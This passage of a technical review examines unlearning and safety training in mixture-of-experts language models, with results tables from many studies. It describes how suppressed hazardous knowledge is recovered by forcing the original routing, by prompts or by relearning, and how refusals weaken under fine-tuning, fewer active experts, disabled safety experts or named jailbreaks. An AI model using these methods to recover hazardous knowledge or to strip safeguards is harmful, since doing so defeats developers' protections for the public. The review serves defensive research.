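| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Even simple fine-tuning preserved similar facts when it changed only the subject's vectors, so the high specificity seems to come from editing the table instead of the experts. The better generalization comes from the rephrasing and the joint calculation.

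The model also reasoned better with facts edited by EngramEdit. On questions that combine up to four facts, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when the model wrote out its steps, and about as accurate as fine-tuning when the model answered directly. Writing out the steps probably helps because they name the subject of each fact, which makes the model look up the edited vectors.

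These results come from the method's developers, who tested it on a single model. EngramEdit requires a model with such a table. The gpt-oss models and Qwen3-30B-A3B have none, so their developers must edit the experts or add an external memory.

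## What stays in the model if the routed experts are left untouched?

Everything the routed experts have learned stays in the checkpoint, even if it no longer appears in the model's answers. This matters little to a developer who only wants to correct an outdated fact, but much more in unlearning, where the goal is to remove certain knowledge from a trained model altogether, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or the text of a copyrighted novel.

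Changes outside the routed experts can block an answer in three ways. A router can send the token to other experts. Attention can pass on a different vector, so that the same expert responds differently. A shared expert can add something that outweighs the routed expert's output. In an invented example, the model completes "The capital of Canada is", routed expert A supplies most of the score for "Ottawa", and the score for "Toronto" is always 7.

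| What the developer changes | "Ottawa" score from expert A | From everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Router picks another expert | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Attention passes on less about Canada | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Shared expert works against "Ottawa" | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Expert A's own weights for this fact | 0 | 4 | 4 |

After any of the four changes, the model answers "Toronto". The changes in the router, attention and shared-expert rows suppress "Ottawa" but leave expert A's matrices as they were, and reversing one small change brings "Ottawa" back. Only the last change removes what expert A held. It produces the same total as the router change, so the model's answer doesn't reveal which of the two was made.

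Changing expert A does not guarantee removal either, because 4 points come from elsewhere. When Bandarkar and colleagues switched off the experts they had identified for a question, more than half of the correct answers stayed correct.

### Tests that tell suppression from removal

The easiest test is to rephrase the question or put a few solved examples before it. If the model then gives the answer it had stopped giving, it still had the knowledge. Failure shows very little, because a different prompt might have worked.

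Probing can show that the model still holds an answer it doesn't output. But in an MoE model, a probe can miss knowledge in an expert the router no longer selects, because that expert produces no activations to probe.

Relearning is a harder test, in which the researcher fine-tunes the model on a few examples of the removed material and then tests it on others. If a handful of examples brings back the rest, the weights must still have held it. The best comparison is a model learning the material for the first time.

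Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has forgotten something. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports several attempts to recover forgotten material from Yi-6B, a dense model that scored 78.9 on that material before unlearning.

| Attempt to recover the material | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights with fewer bits | 0.00 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 0.01 |
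| Adversarial prompts | 0.03 |
| Relearning | 78.21 |

The knowledge was gone by every test except relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to unlearning methods mostly changing the model's internal vectors along a few dominant directions, where fine-tuning easily reverses the changes. Changes along the minor directions are harder to undo, so the paper proposes a method that targets those directions. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) instead has the model unlearn the material while a simulated attacker tries to relearn it.

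### Is unlearning one expert enough?

Most unlearning methods use two sets of text, a forget set with the unwanted material and a retain set with ordinary text. A common method, gradient difference, minimizes

−(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

which makes the model worse at predicting the first and keeps it good at predicting the second. Gradient ascent in its plain form uses only the first term. Researchers often measure the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. They use MMLU, a collection of exam questions, to check what else the model has lost.

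In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were the first to study unlearning in MoE models systematically. When they applied four standard methods to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, these models lost much more general ability than two dense models did. They then used gradient ascent on different parts of the MoE models.

| What trains | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
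|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Routers and experts | 29.5% | 33.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |

In the "routers only" row, the models did no better than guessing on the hazardous questions, although no expert had changed. Putting the old routers back would restore the original model exactly. The models also failed most of the ordinary exam questions, so this was not selective forgetting. But the result does show that you can't tell from a WMDP score near 25% what the experts still contain.

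Zhuang's team traced the damage to the choice of experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, text on one hazardous topic goes mostly to 6 to 9 of the 64 routed experts in a layer. As unlearning continued, the routers gradually replaced these experts with others. The forget loss improved, but unlearning was now changing experts that had never held the target knowledge, which damaged unrelated abilities. Freezing the routers did not prevent this, for the same reason as in fine-tuning.

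The team's remedy, SEUF, picks the single expert to which the router gives the most weight on the forget set. It trains only that expert and its router, which together hold 0.06% of the model's weights, and adds a loss term to keep the router choosing that expert. Combined with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal vectors on hazardous text, SEUF reduced Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score to 25.4% and left MMLU at 53.5%. RMU without SEUF left MMLU at only 35.6%. Training a randomly chosen expert instead left the WMDP score higher, at 35.1%.

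Applying gradient ascent to more experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered MMLU further for about the same level of forgetting. MMLU was 51.0% after changing one expert, 28.5% after changing the top three experts from different layers, and 35.5% after changing the top routed expert and four shared experts. Shared experts process every token, so changing them affects everything the model does.

These results are a good reason to keep the edit small, at least to preserve the model's other abilities. But SEUF leaves five or more of the busiest experts unchanged in the layer it edits, and every expert in the other layers. Zhuang and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge with one kind of attack, which optimizes a string of text to make the model comply. After 400 attempts on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the score on the forgotten material was still 1%.

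#### Several experts with better protection

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, argue that one expert is too few and that the damage from changing several has another cause. An expert receives gradients only from its own tokens, so its total gradient under gradient difference is

−pᶠ × (average forget gradient) + λ × pʳ × (average retain gradient)

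where pᶠ and pʳ are the fractions of forget and retain tokens that reach the expert. Suppose an expert runs on 30% of the forget tokens but only 3% of the retain tokens. With λ = 1 and average gradients of similar size, the pressure to forget is ten times as strong as the protection. Raising λ to 10 would balance this expert, but an expert that runs on 30% of both sets would then get ten times too much protection.

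Their method, TRACE, selects every expert whose pᶠ is unusually high compared with the model's other experts and freezes all other weights. It then gives more weight to the retain tokens that reach the selected experts, to bring pʳ closer to pᶠ. This lengthened training by about 5% in one test. The table compares TRACE with earlier methods. WMDP is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores, and "expert-specialized" is the 2024 fine-tuning method that trains the most relevant experts in each layer.

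| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| Expert-specialized | 28.3% | 53.2% | 24.9% | 51.0% |
| TRACE, selection only | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

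Most of the improvement comes from the choice of experts. The reweighting that the paper emphasizes adds only one or two points on MMLU. Reweighting mattered more when Xie's team made Qwen3-30B-A3B forget the Harry Potter novels, with a fan encyclopedia as the retain set. Selection alone reduced the retain score from 62.5 to 55.2, while the full method raised it to 66.0. The score probably rose above the original because the model learned new material from the encyclopedia.

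Xie's results seem to contradict Zhuang's finding that one expert works best. This is probably because Zhuang's comparison used gradient ascent, which doesn't protect the selected experts with retain text, so each additional expert added more damage.

### Forcing the model to use its original experts

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether unlearning had left knowledge in experts that the router now avoids. They recorded which experts the original model used for each WMDP question. Where the unlearned model chose different experts, they overrode its router to use the original ones. They also tried two attacks that need no access to the weights: adding five solved examples to the prompt and rephrasing the question as a poem. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions.

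| Unlearning method | Normal | Original experts forced | Five examples in prompt | Question as a poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection of routing | 26% | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| SEUF | 25% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| GRIP | 24% | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| Dense model, for comparison | 25% | – | 27% | 28% |

Forcing the model to use the original experts raised accuracy by 11 points without any protection and by 8 points with SEUF. This changed no weights, so some of the knowledge had only been suppressed, even when SEUF had changed the expert that seemed most relevant.

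The 11 points are the difference in accuracy over all questions, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as a recovery of 11% of the forgotten questions. As a share of what the model had lost, the recovery must be larger. If unlearning had lowered accuracy from 50% to 26%, for example, 11 points would be almost half of the loss. Accuracy still stayed well below what a model with intact knowledge would normally achieve, so the unlearning had probably also damaged some of the knowledge or the path to it.

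Putting five examples in the prompt worked as well as forcing the experts, so an attacker would not need the weights to recover this much. The result also shows that SEUF's original attack test was narrow, although Zhuang's team used a different model and benchmark.

GRIP, the method in the third row, restricts how the router may change. For each expert, it removes any part of the router update that would alter the expert's score on retain text that used the expert before. On other retain text, the score may change, but not enough for the expert to enter the top k. The same router vector also scores hazardous text, so the router is less free to steer that text away from an expert, and unlearning has to change the experts themselves. With RMU, GRIP left accuracy on retained knowledge at 65%, compared with 58% for SEUF and 35% without protection. Training took 1.71 times as long. A faster version,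 which corrects the routers once after unlearning, takes 1.21 times as long.

Simply freezing the routers was no substitute. Retained accuracy was 32%, and the routers still chose many different experts, consistent with what Zhuang's team found. To preserve the routing, a developer has to control what reaches the routers or compensate for it.

### How much of the evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models?

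The direct evidence supports only the claim that training the routers alone can hide knowledge without changing any expert, and that forcing the model to use the original experts can bring some of it back. But the forced-expert test comes from one research group, and all three studies used models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. None of the three includes relearning or probing in its main experiments.

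Evidence that a few examples can restore almost all unlearned knowledge comes mainly from dense models like Yi-6B. *BLADE* (2026) reports that two recent methods, BLADE and PDU, still become less effective when models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters are trained on the forget set again. Because that test uses the whole forget set, it cannot show whether the models recovered the old knowledge or learned it anew.

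It is unclear how these results carry over to MoE models. Relearning could be easier, because the attacker may only need to retrain the routers, a tiny part of the model, to reach intact experts. It could also be harder, because if the router no longer picks the expert that holds the knowledge, that expert gets no gradient from the relearning examples, and the model may learn them somewhere else. One way to test which effect is stronger would be to apply SEUF or TRACE to a model, fine-tune it on a few hazardous questions, and test it on the others.

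Until someone has done this, a developer should assume that untouched experts still hold usable knowledge. The case for assuming this is strongest for methods that change only routers, attention or shared experts. There is less reason to assume it for methods that change many relevant experts, but even these have passed only some of the available tests.

### Building a model with removable experts

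Removal is easier if the developer plans for it before training. In the theoretical construction by Nandakumar and colleagues, each task has its own expert, so deleting that expert would delete the facts in its table. Ordinary training does not produce such a clean division, and the shared parts learn from all of the text.

FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, developed at the Allen Institute for AI, enforces the division by training each expert separately.

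1. The developers train a dense model with 7 billion parameters on public text.
2. Each data owner copies its feed-forward blocks and trains the copy on private text, next to the original blocks. The original blocks and attention stay frozen.
3. Each owner also trains one router vector for the new expert, starting from an average of vectors that represent the owner's documents.
4. The developers put all experts and router vectors into one MoE model. Nobody has to train it on the combined data.

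To remove a data source, the team deletes its expert and router vector. No other expert or attention weight was trained on that data. An optional final step tunes all the router vectors on public documents chosen to resemble the private ones, so a faint trace of the private data could remain through that choice. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its other scores hardly changed.

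The team also tested whether the model would reproduce its training text. They gave it the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how often any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. The rate was 0.7% with the mathematics expert and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on these documents.

Training experts separately lowers quality somewhat. In a test with four data sources, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points over 24 tasks. An ordinary MoE model scored 46.3 with the same training compute, but 51.5 with the same data and about twice the compute. FlexOlmo also loses much of the computation an MoE model usually saves. Its full version has eight wide experts and uses four per token, so 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters are active.

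This guarantee covers documents rather than the facts in them, so if a news event also appears in the public text, the model may still contain information about it after the news expert is removed. The developer can only remove whole data sources, so the design doesn't help with a dangerous paragraph in an otherwise useful collection of scientific papers.

The shared parts can also undermine removal in models assembled from separately trained ones. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a system that averages the original models' attention and other non-expert weights. If a developer deletes an expert but keeps the full average, it still includes weights from the model the expert came from. The paper therefore recommends the full average only where perfect unlearning is unnecessary.

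#### Confining knowledge during training

A developer can also train one model on all the text but control which weights learn from the unwanted part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this idea, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined it. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward positions in every layer for the target knowledge, and treat three kinds of text differently:

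- On text with the target knowledge, the whole model runs, but only the reserved weights learn.
- On text that is clearly harmless, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On text without a clear label, everything runs and learns as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates some labelling errors because the reserved weights respond most strongly to text on the target subject, so even unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights.

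Shilov's team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The model needed about 6% more compute to reach the same quality on other subjects. The team then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model's biology loss back to the level of a model with ordinary training.

| How the developers removed biology | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
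| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Reserved weights, set to zero | 92 million |

The reserved weights gave as much protection as the strictest filter and seven times as much as unlearning after training. This is the clearest relearning result because the comparison includes models that never trained on articles classified as biology.

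The model was thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and was not an MoE model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a related method with separate modules on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The targets included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its text out of the training data, and the removed ability was harder to recover by fine-tuning than after ordinary unlearning. As the models grew, filtering removed more of the targeted abilities, while the loss on other abilities stayed small.

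Recent projects apply similar ideas to routed experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts in existing MoE models, including Gemma 4, and compares this with nine unlearning methods. *From Facts to Personas* (2026) first trains experts to separate the roles a model can play, then unlearns one role. The gradients go mainly to that role's experts, and routing on the retained roles stays stable. This method still relies on unlearning, whereas deleting an expert removes its weights entirely.

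### Filtering the training text

Data filtering removes unwanted text before training, so neither the experts nor the shared parts learn from it. It works the same way for dense and MoE models and needs no special design. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that use it.

The main difficulty is deciding which documents to leave out of the training text. Shilov's team reports that a classifier for hazardous biology from an earlier study caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it would have removed over 8% of the training text, more than half of it unnecessarily. A less strict filter keeps more useful text but also misses more hazardous documents. In the team's experiments with a small bilingual model, even a few missed documents made filtering much less effective, while reserved weights lost their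 effect more slowly.

If a developer discovers a problem after training a model on filtered text, the only exact remedy is to repeat the whole training run without the unwanted text. Filtering also produces one model for everyone, while removable modules let a developer keep the full version for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and give the reduced one to others.

### What this means for open-weight releases

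If unlearning fails, a company that runs its model on its own servers can block suspicious requests, refuse to let users fine-tune the model, or replace it. None of this works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They can retrain it, change its routing and try any number of prompts without the developer noticing, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies they already have.

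Zhu and colleagues describe their forced-expert test as a worst-case diagnosis, not a realistic attack, partly because it needs full access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. The exact test also needs a record of the original routing. Outsiders usually lack that record, but they could search for useful experts or retrain the routers instead.

If the unlearning is in a separate adapter, a user can leave the adapter out, so developers merge it into the weights. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested whether merging also makes relearning harder, though for a behaviour and not factual knowledge. After ten relearning examples, the merged model showed the unwanted behaviour in only 2% to 3% of new cases. After 25, it did so in 88%, so merging delayed relearning by a few training steps.

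For a public release, leaving the knowledge out of the checkpoint is therefore safer than blocking access to it. A developer can filter the training text, or confine the knowledge to certain experts and remove their weights from the files before publication. If the weights stay in the files and the router merely avoids those experts, anyone can still use them. Even after the weights are removed, a determined user can teach the model the missing subject from other sources. The 92 million tokens in Shilov's test would be a small fine-tuning job for a well-equipped group, although a larger model and a harder subject might need a different amount.

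## Does safety training hold when experts or routing change?

Safety training teaches an already trained model to refuse harmful requests, but it usually leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. Several MoE models refused less reliably after being fine-tuned on harmless text or set to run fewer experts per token. Other models were just as safe, or even safer, when running fewer experts. Refusal depends on both the routed experts and the shared parts of the model, in proportions that differ widely between models.

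Researchers test refusal with plain harmful requests and with jailbreaks, which wrap a request in text meant to get past the safety training. They also check for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### How researchers find safety-critical experts

A safety-critical expert is a routed expert on which a safety behaviour, such as refusal, measurably depends. The search usually starts with routing counts. In *SAFEx* (2025), researchers from Shenzhen University and ByteDance counted how often each expert ran on plain harmful requests and on jailbreak versions of them. They repeated the count on several random samples and kept only the experts that were among the busiest in every sample. They then sorted these experts into two groups:

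- Experts that were busy on both plain requests and jailbreaks presumably detect harmful content.
- Experts that were busy only on the plain requests presumably produce the refusal.

The detection group is doubtful because it would also include any expert that is active on all kinds of text. The evidence for the refusal group is stronger. Switching off 12 of its experts, out of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, lowered the refusal rate by 22%, so even a small edit can weaken refusals.

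Routing counts show only that the use of certain experts correlates with a behaviour. In a necessity test, researchers remove or reset those experts and check whether the behaviour disappears. In a sufficiency test, they put the experts into a model that lacks the behaviour and check whether it appears. An expert can pass one test and fail the other. If one expert recognizes a harmful request and another produces the refusal, both are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. If two experts can each produce the refusal alone, removing just one won't stop it, so neither is necessary even though each is sufficient.

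### How fine-tuning moves harmful prompts

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how far fine-tuning shifts the routing of harmful requests. For each router, they compared the probabilities it gave to the experts at the last token of the request:

drift = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of expert i in the safety-trained model and qᵢ is its probability after fine-tuning. If the probabilities of three experts change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the drift is 0.21. The drift is zero if the probabilities don't change.

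In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the drift and the share of unsafe responses rose together during fine-tuning, even when the training text was 5,500 ordinary instructions. Mixing 500 harmful examples into 5,000 task examples made both effects much larger. In OLMoE, the upper layers drifted most. The researchers suggest this is because models distinguish harmful requests clearly only after the middle layers.

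Their method, SafeMoE, penalizes the drift. Before fine-tuning, it records the original routing probabilities for 100 harmful requests. It then interrupts the task training at regular intervals, usually once per pass through the data, for training steps that reduce the average drift on these requests over all layers. When measuring drift, it divides the routers' raw scores by a constant called the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates the penalty on the highest-scoring experts. For example, raw scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 88% and 12% at 0.5.

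The table shows results for two tasks, summarizing dialogues and writing database queries, with the harmful examples mixed in. The summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the query score is the percentage of exact matches. "Unsafe" is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that an AI classifier labelled unsafe.

| Model and task | Task score: original | Fine-tuned | With SafeMoE | Unsafe: original | Fine-tuned | With SafeMoE |
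|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 31.8 | 49.3 | 48.9 | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| OLMoE, queries | 43.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 0 | 64 | 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 36.6 | 50.4 | 50.6 | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, queries | 38.4 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 3 | 37 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 34.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, queries | 29.6 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 0 | 72 | 4 |

The penalty lowered task scores by at most one point and added about 2% to training time. It also worked when Kim's team trained all of OLMoE's weights instead of adapters, and when they fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on harmful examples alone, where 84% of responses were unsafe without the penalty and 7% with it. Applying the penalty only to the upper half of OLMoE's layers gave similar protection.

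Kim and colleagues conclude that routing is central to safety in MoE models, but their results show only that the penalty works, not that routing is the reason. The penalty also discourages changes to attention and earlier experts that would alter the routers' input on harmful requests, so it may protect safety behaviour in the shared parts too.

### Safety training that only changes the routing

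Keeping a model's original routing also preserves its existing weaknesses. When Liang and colleagues tested SafeMoE against jailbreaks that already worked on OLMoE, the share of harmless responses rose by only 6 to 8 percentage points. Removing such weaknesses requires new safety training, which can result in what Liang's team calls an alignment shortcut, where the router learns to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, while the experts that answered them remain unchanged.

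To test for it, the researchers fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to refuse jailbreaks. They then made the fine-tuned model use the original model's routing while reading the prompt, much like the forced-expert test for unlearning. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses to three types of jailbreak. RASA is the researchers' own method.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
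|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

When the original routing was restored, full fine-tuning kept only a quarter to a half of its improvement. So it had repaired some of the weakness in the weights, but most of the gain depended on the new routing. The comparison somewhat favours RASA, because RASA changes the routing five to nine times less by the drift measure, so restoring the old routing disturbs a RASA model less.

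#### Repairing experts and routers in turn

RASA separates the two kinds of change by alternating between them.

1. The program pairs plain harmful requests that the model refuses with jailbreak versions that it answers. It checks the pairs again in every round, because a repaired model may no longer answer some of the jailbreaks.
2. For each expert, it subtracts how often the expert runs on the refused requests from how often it runs on the successful jailbreaks. It selects the experts with the largest differences.
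3. It freezes the routers and all other experts and trains the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks.
4. It freezes the experts and trains the routers to treat jailbreaks like the refused requests, using the same kind of drift penalty as SafeMoE.

The router step is necessary because some weak experts remain unrepaired, and a new jailbreak might activate them. It also keeps the router from sending more harmless requests to the experts that have just learned to refuse, and over-refusal increased without this step.

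After training on all three types of jailbreak, OLMoE gave harmless responses 98% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 100%, up from 4% to 9% before training. Mathematics and exam scores did not fall, but over-refusal rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. With full fine-tuning, over-refusal was between 50% and 97%.

Liang's team reports that the protection carries over to jailbreaks left out of training. But when the model trained on only one type of jailbreak, harmlessness on the other two rose in six of the twelve comparisons and fell in the other six, so training on several types is important. An OLMoE model trained on all three also gave harmless responses to 87% to 99% of a separate collection of harmful requests. An attack designed to steer around the repaired experts succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning. Attacks that adapt over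 several turns of conversation remain a weakness, and even an extended version of RASA gave harmless responses to only 45% to 55% of them.

#### What the necessity and sufficiency tests add

To test whether the changes to the selected experts were necessary, the researchers reset only those experts in the repaired OLMoE to their original weights. Harmlessness fell from 100% to 31%. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 92%, but this control is weak because RASA had not changed most of those experts.

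A more informative test put only the repaired experts into the original model and kept its old routers. Harmlessness rose from 10% to 74%, so the repaired experts provide most of the protection, although the retrained routers add to it.

Both tests show where RASA put the new refusal behaviour. They don't show which parts of the original model produced its refusals.

### Refusal outside the routed experts

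Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in dense models depends largely on a single direction in the running vector, the average difference between the vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for this direction in three MoE models. They estimated it once from the whole running vector after a layer, which includes contributions from attention and all earlier layers, and once from the output of a single expert in that layer. They compared how strongly each estimate affected refusal.

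The table shows how much of the whole vector's effect a single expert recovered. A system prompt is a set of instructions the developer places before the user's text.

| Model | No system prompt | Short instruction to refuse | Longer safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69% | 53% | 16% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 49% | 9% | 1% |

The average is 54%, but results vary widely. One expert's output contained nearly all of the signal in OLMoE, but almost none in Mixtral with a safety prompt. The researchers suggest that attention carries refusals that follow from written instructions, while the experts hold refusals learned in training. When they could choose the expert from any layer, the average rose to 78%, so the signal is present in several places. But an expert's input already contains whatever earlier layers have added, so finding the signal in its output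 does not prove that the expert created it.

These three models have no shared experts. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that do. Safety-relevant inner positions were 63% to 89% as dense in the shared experts as in the routed experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the 63% case, the shared expert is as wide as the four routed experts that a token uses combined. If the safety-relevant positions in the routed experts are spread evenly among them, the shared expert supplies about 39% of the safety-relevant positions that run on each token, although it holds 6% of the layer's expert weights.

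SEAL adds safety training through adapters on the shared experts only, so the training takes effect whichever experts the router chooses. The adapters have at most 0.25% as many weights as the model. They reduced attack success rates by up to 60% and lowered the average score on five capability tests by at most 1.4%. Developers can therefore strengthen refusals without changing any routed expert.

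### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement about where refusal is located. Liang's team ran its necessity and sufficiency tests on OLMoE, where Marbut's team found almost the full refusal signal in single experts. The same tests might give a less clear result on Mixtral, although Liang's team found the alignment shortcut there too.

The studies also use the term "safety-critical expert" differently. In *SAFEx*, the experts that produce refusals are active when the model refuses, whereas RASA selects experts that are more active when the model fails to refuse. Two lists of safety-critical experts for the same model may therefore differ.

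Marbut and colleagues found that routing counts did not reliably identify the experts with a useful refusal signal. Experts chosen by routing count did better than random ones only in gpt-oss-20b. The counts may have performed poorly partly because they included only the highest-scoring expert for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, that expert has only 1.1 times the router weight of the fourth-highest, so the count leaves out three experts with nearly equal influence. Liang's team counted all active experts and checked its selection with a second method that measures influence through gradients. The two selections overlapped about nine times as much as chance would predict.

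The two studies also disagree about layers. Kim's team found the most drift in OLMoE's upper layers, while 86% to 96% of RASA's expert selections in the same model were in the lowest four of its 16 layers. But Kim compared routing before and after fine-tuning, whereas Liang compared routing on jailbreaks and on plain requests. RASA's selection method also exaggerates the contrast. The average difference in expert activity was similar in all layers, but it varied more from batch to batch in the early ones, so early experts more often had the largest differences.

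Studies disagree about how safe the original OLMoE is. On requests from the same collection, Kim's team found no unsafe responses, while Marbut's team found that the model answered 64% of the requests. The teams used different AI judges and possibly different releases of the model. Scores from separate studies are therefore a poor basis for deciding which model or method is safer.

### What compression does to refusals

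The most detailed evidence on compression comes from running fewer experts per token, which makes the model faster but keeps all experts in memory. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, kept about two thirds to three quarters of the active experts and gave each model the same 472 harmful requests before and after the reduction. The table shows how often the models complied when a jailbreak told them not to refuse. "Rescaled" means the layer divides the chosen experts' routing weights by their sum.

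| Model | Experts per token | Rescaled? | Complied before | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | no | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | no | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | no | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | yes | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 → 3 | yes | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | yes | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | yes | 86.9% | −5.3 |

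Scores on the MMLU exam questions fell by at most 1.8 points, so an accuracy test would have missed the problem. Human reviewers, counting only clearly harmful answers, confirmed an increase of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE. The model's compliance with requests without a jailbreak did not change overall.

Rescaling explains much of the pattern. If four experts have weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, removing the last one lowers their total from 0.7 to 0.6. Some models rescale the remaining weights so that they total 1. Without rescaling, the routed experts contribute less. Lowering the weights without removing any expert increased compliance in all three affected models.

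With fewer experts, the running vector at the end of the prompt also moved along the refusal direction towards the harmless side. Moving it back removed 97% of the increase that arose at the first generated token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. The routed experts thus interact with the shared parts by contributing to a signal in the running vector, which every later layer receives.

Most of the damage occurred while the model read the prompt and produced its first few tokens. SafeStart therefore runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer after that. With this method, the change in compliance was between −0.6 and +1.3 points in the three affected models. It kept at least 85% of the speed gain in batches of 8 and 32. SafeStart is less reliable when a jailbreak dictates the opening words of the answer. In one such test with Ling-lite, compliance rose more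 with SafeStart than without it.

#### Deleting experts

There is less evidence on methods that delete experts permanently. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports that scores on tests of gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgment stayed broadly stable after pruning. None of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the paper recommends a targeted safety evaluation before any compressed model is deployed. Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Szentmiklossy and others, which found that permanent compression of MoE models can reduce safety.

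#### Lower precision

Quantization has no consistent effect on refusals. The 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer active experts, but its compliance under the same jailbreak fell by 8.5 points. Other 4-bit results come from dense models. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits, although it kept its accuracy best of the models tested. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that one small model refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks 5.7 points more often after quantization, while another refused them 8.6 points less often. A general loss of ability did not explain the shifts.

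An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested lower precision for the data that attention keeps about earlier tokens, without changing the weights. The table shows Mixtral's results on 320 harmful requests. At 16 bits, it refused 37.5% of them.

| Bits | Refusal rate | Earlier refusals that became answers |
|---|---|---|
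| 8 | 36.2% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 38.4% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 95.8% |

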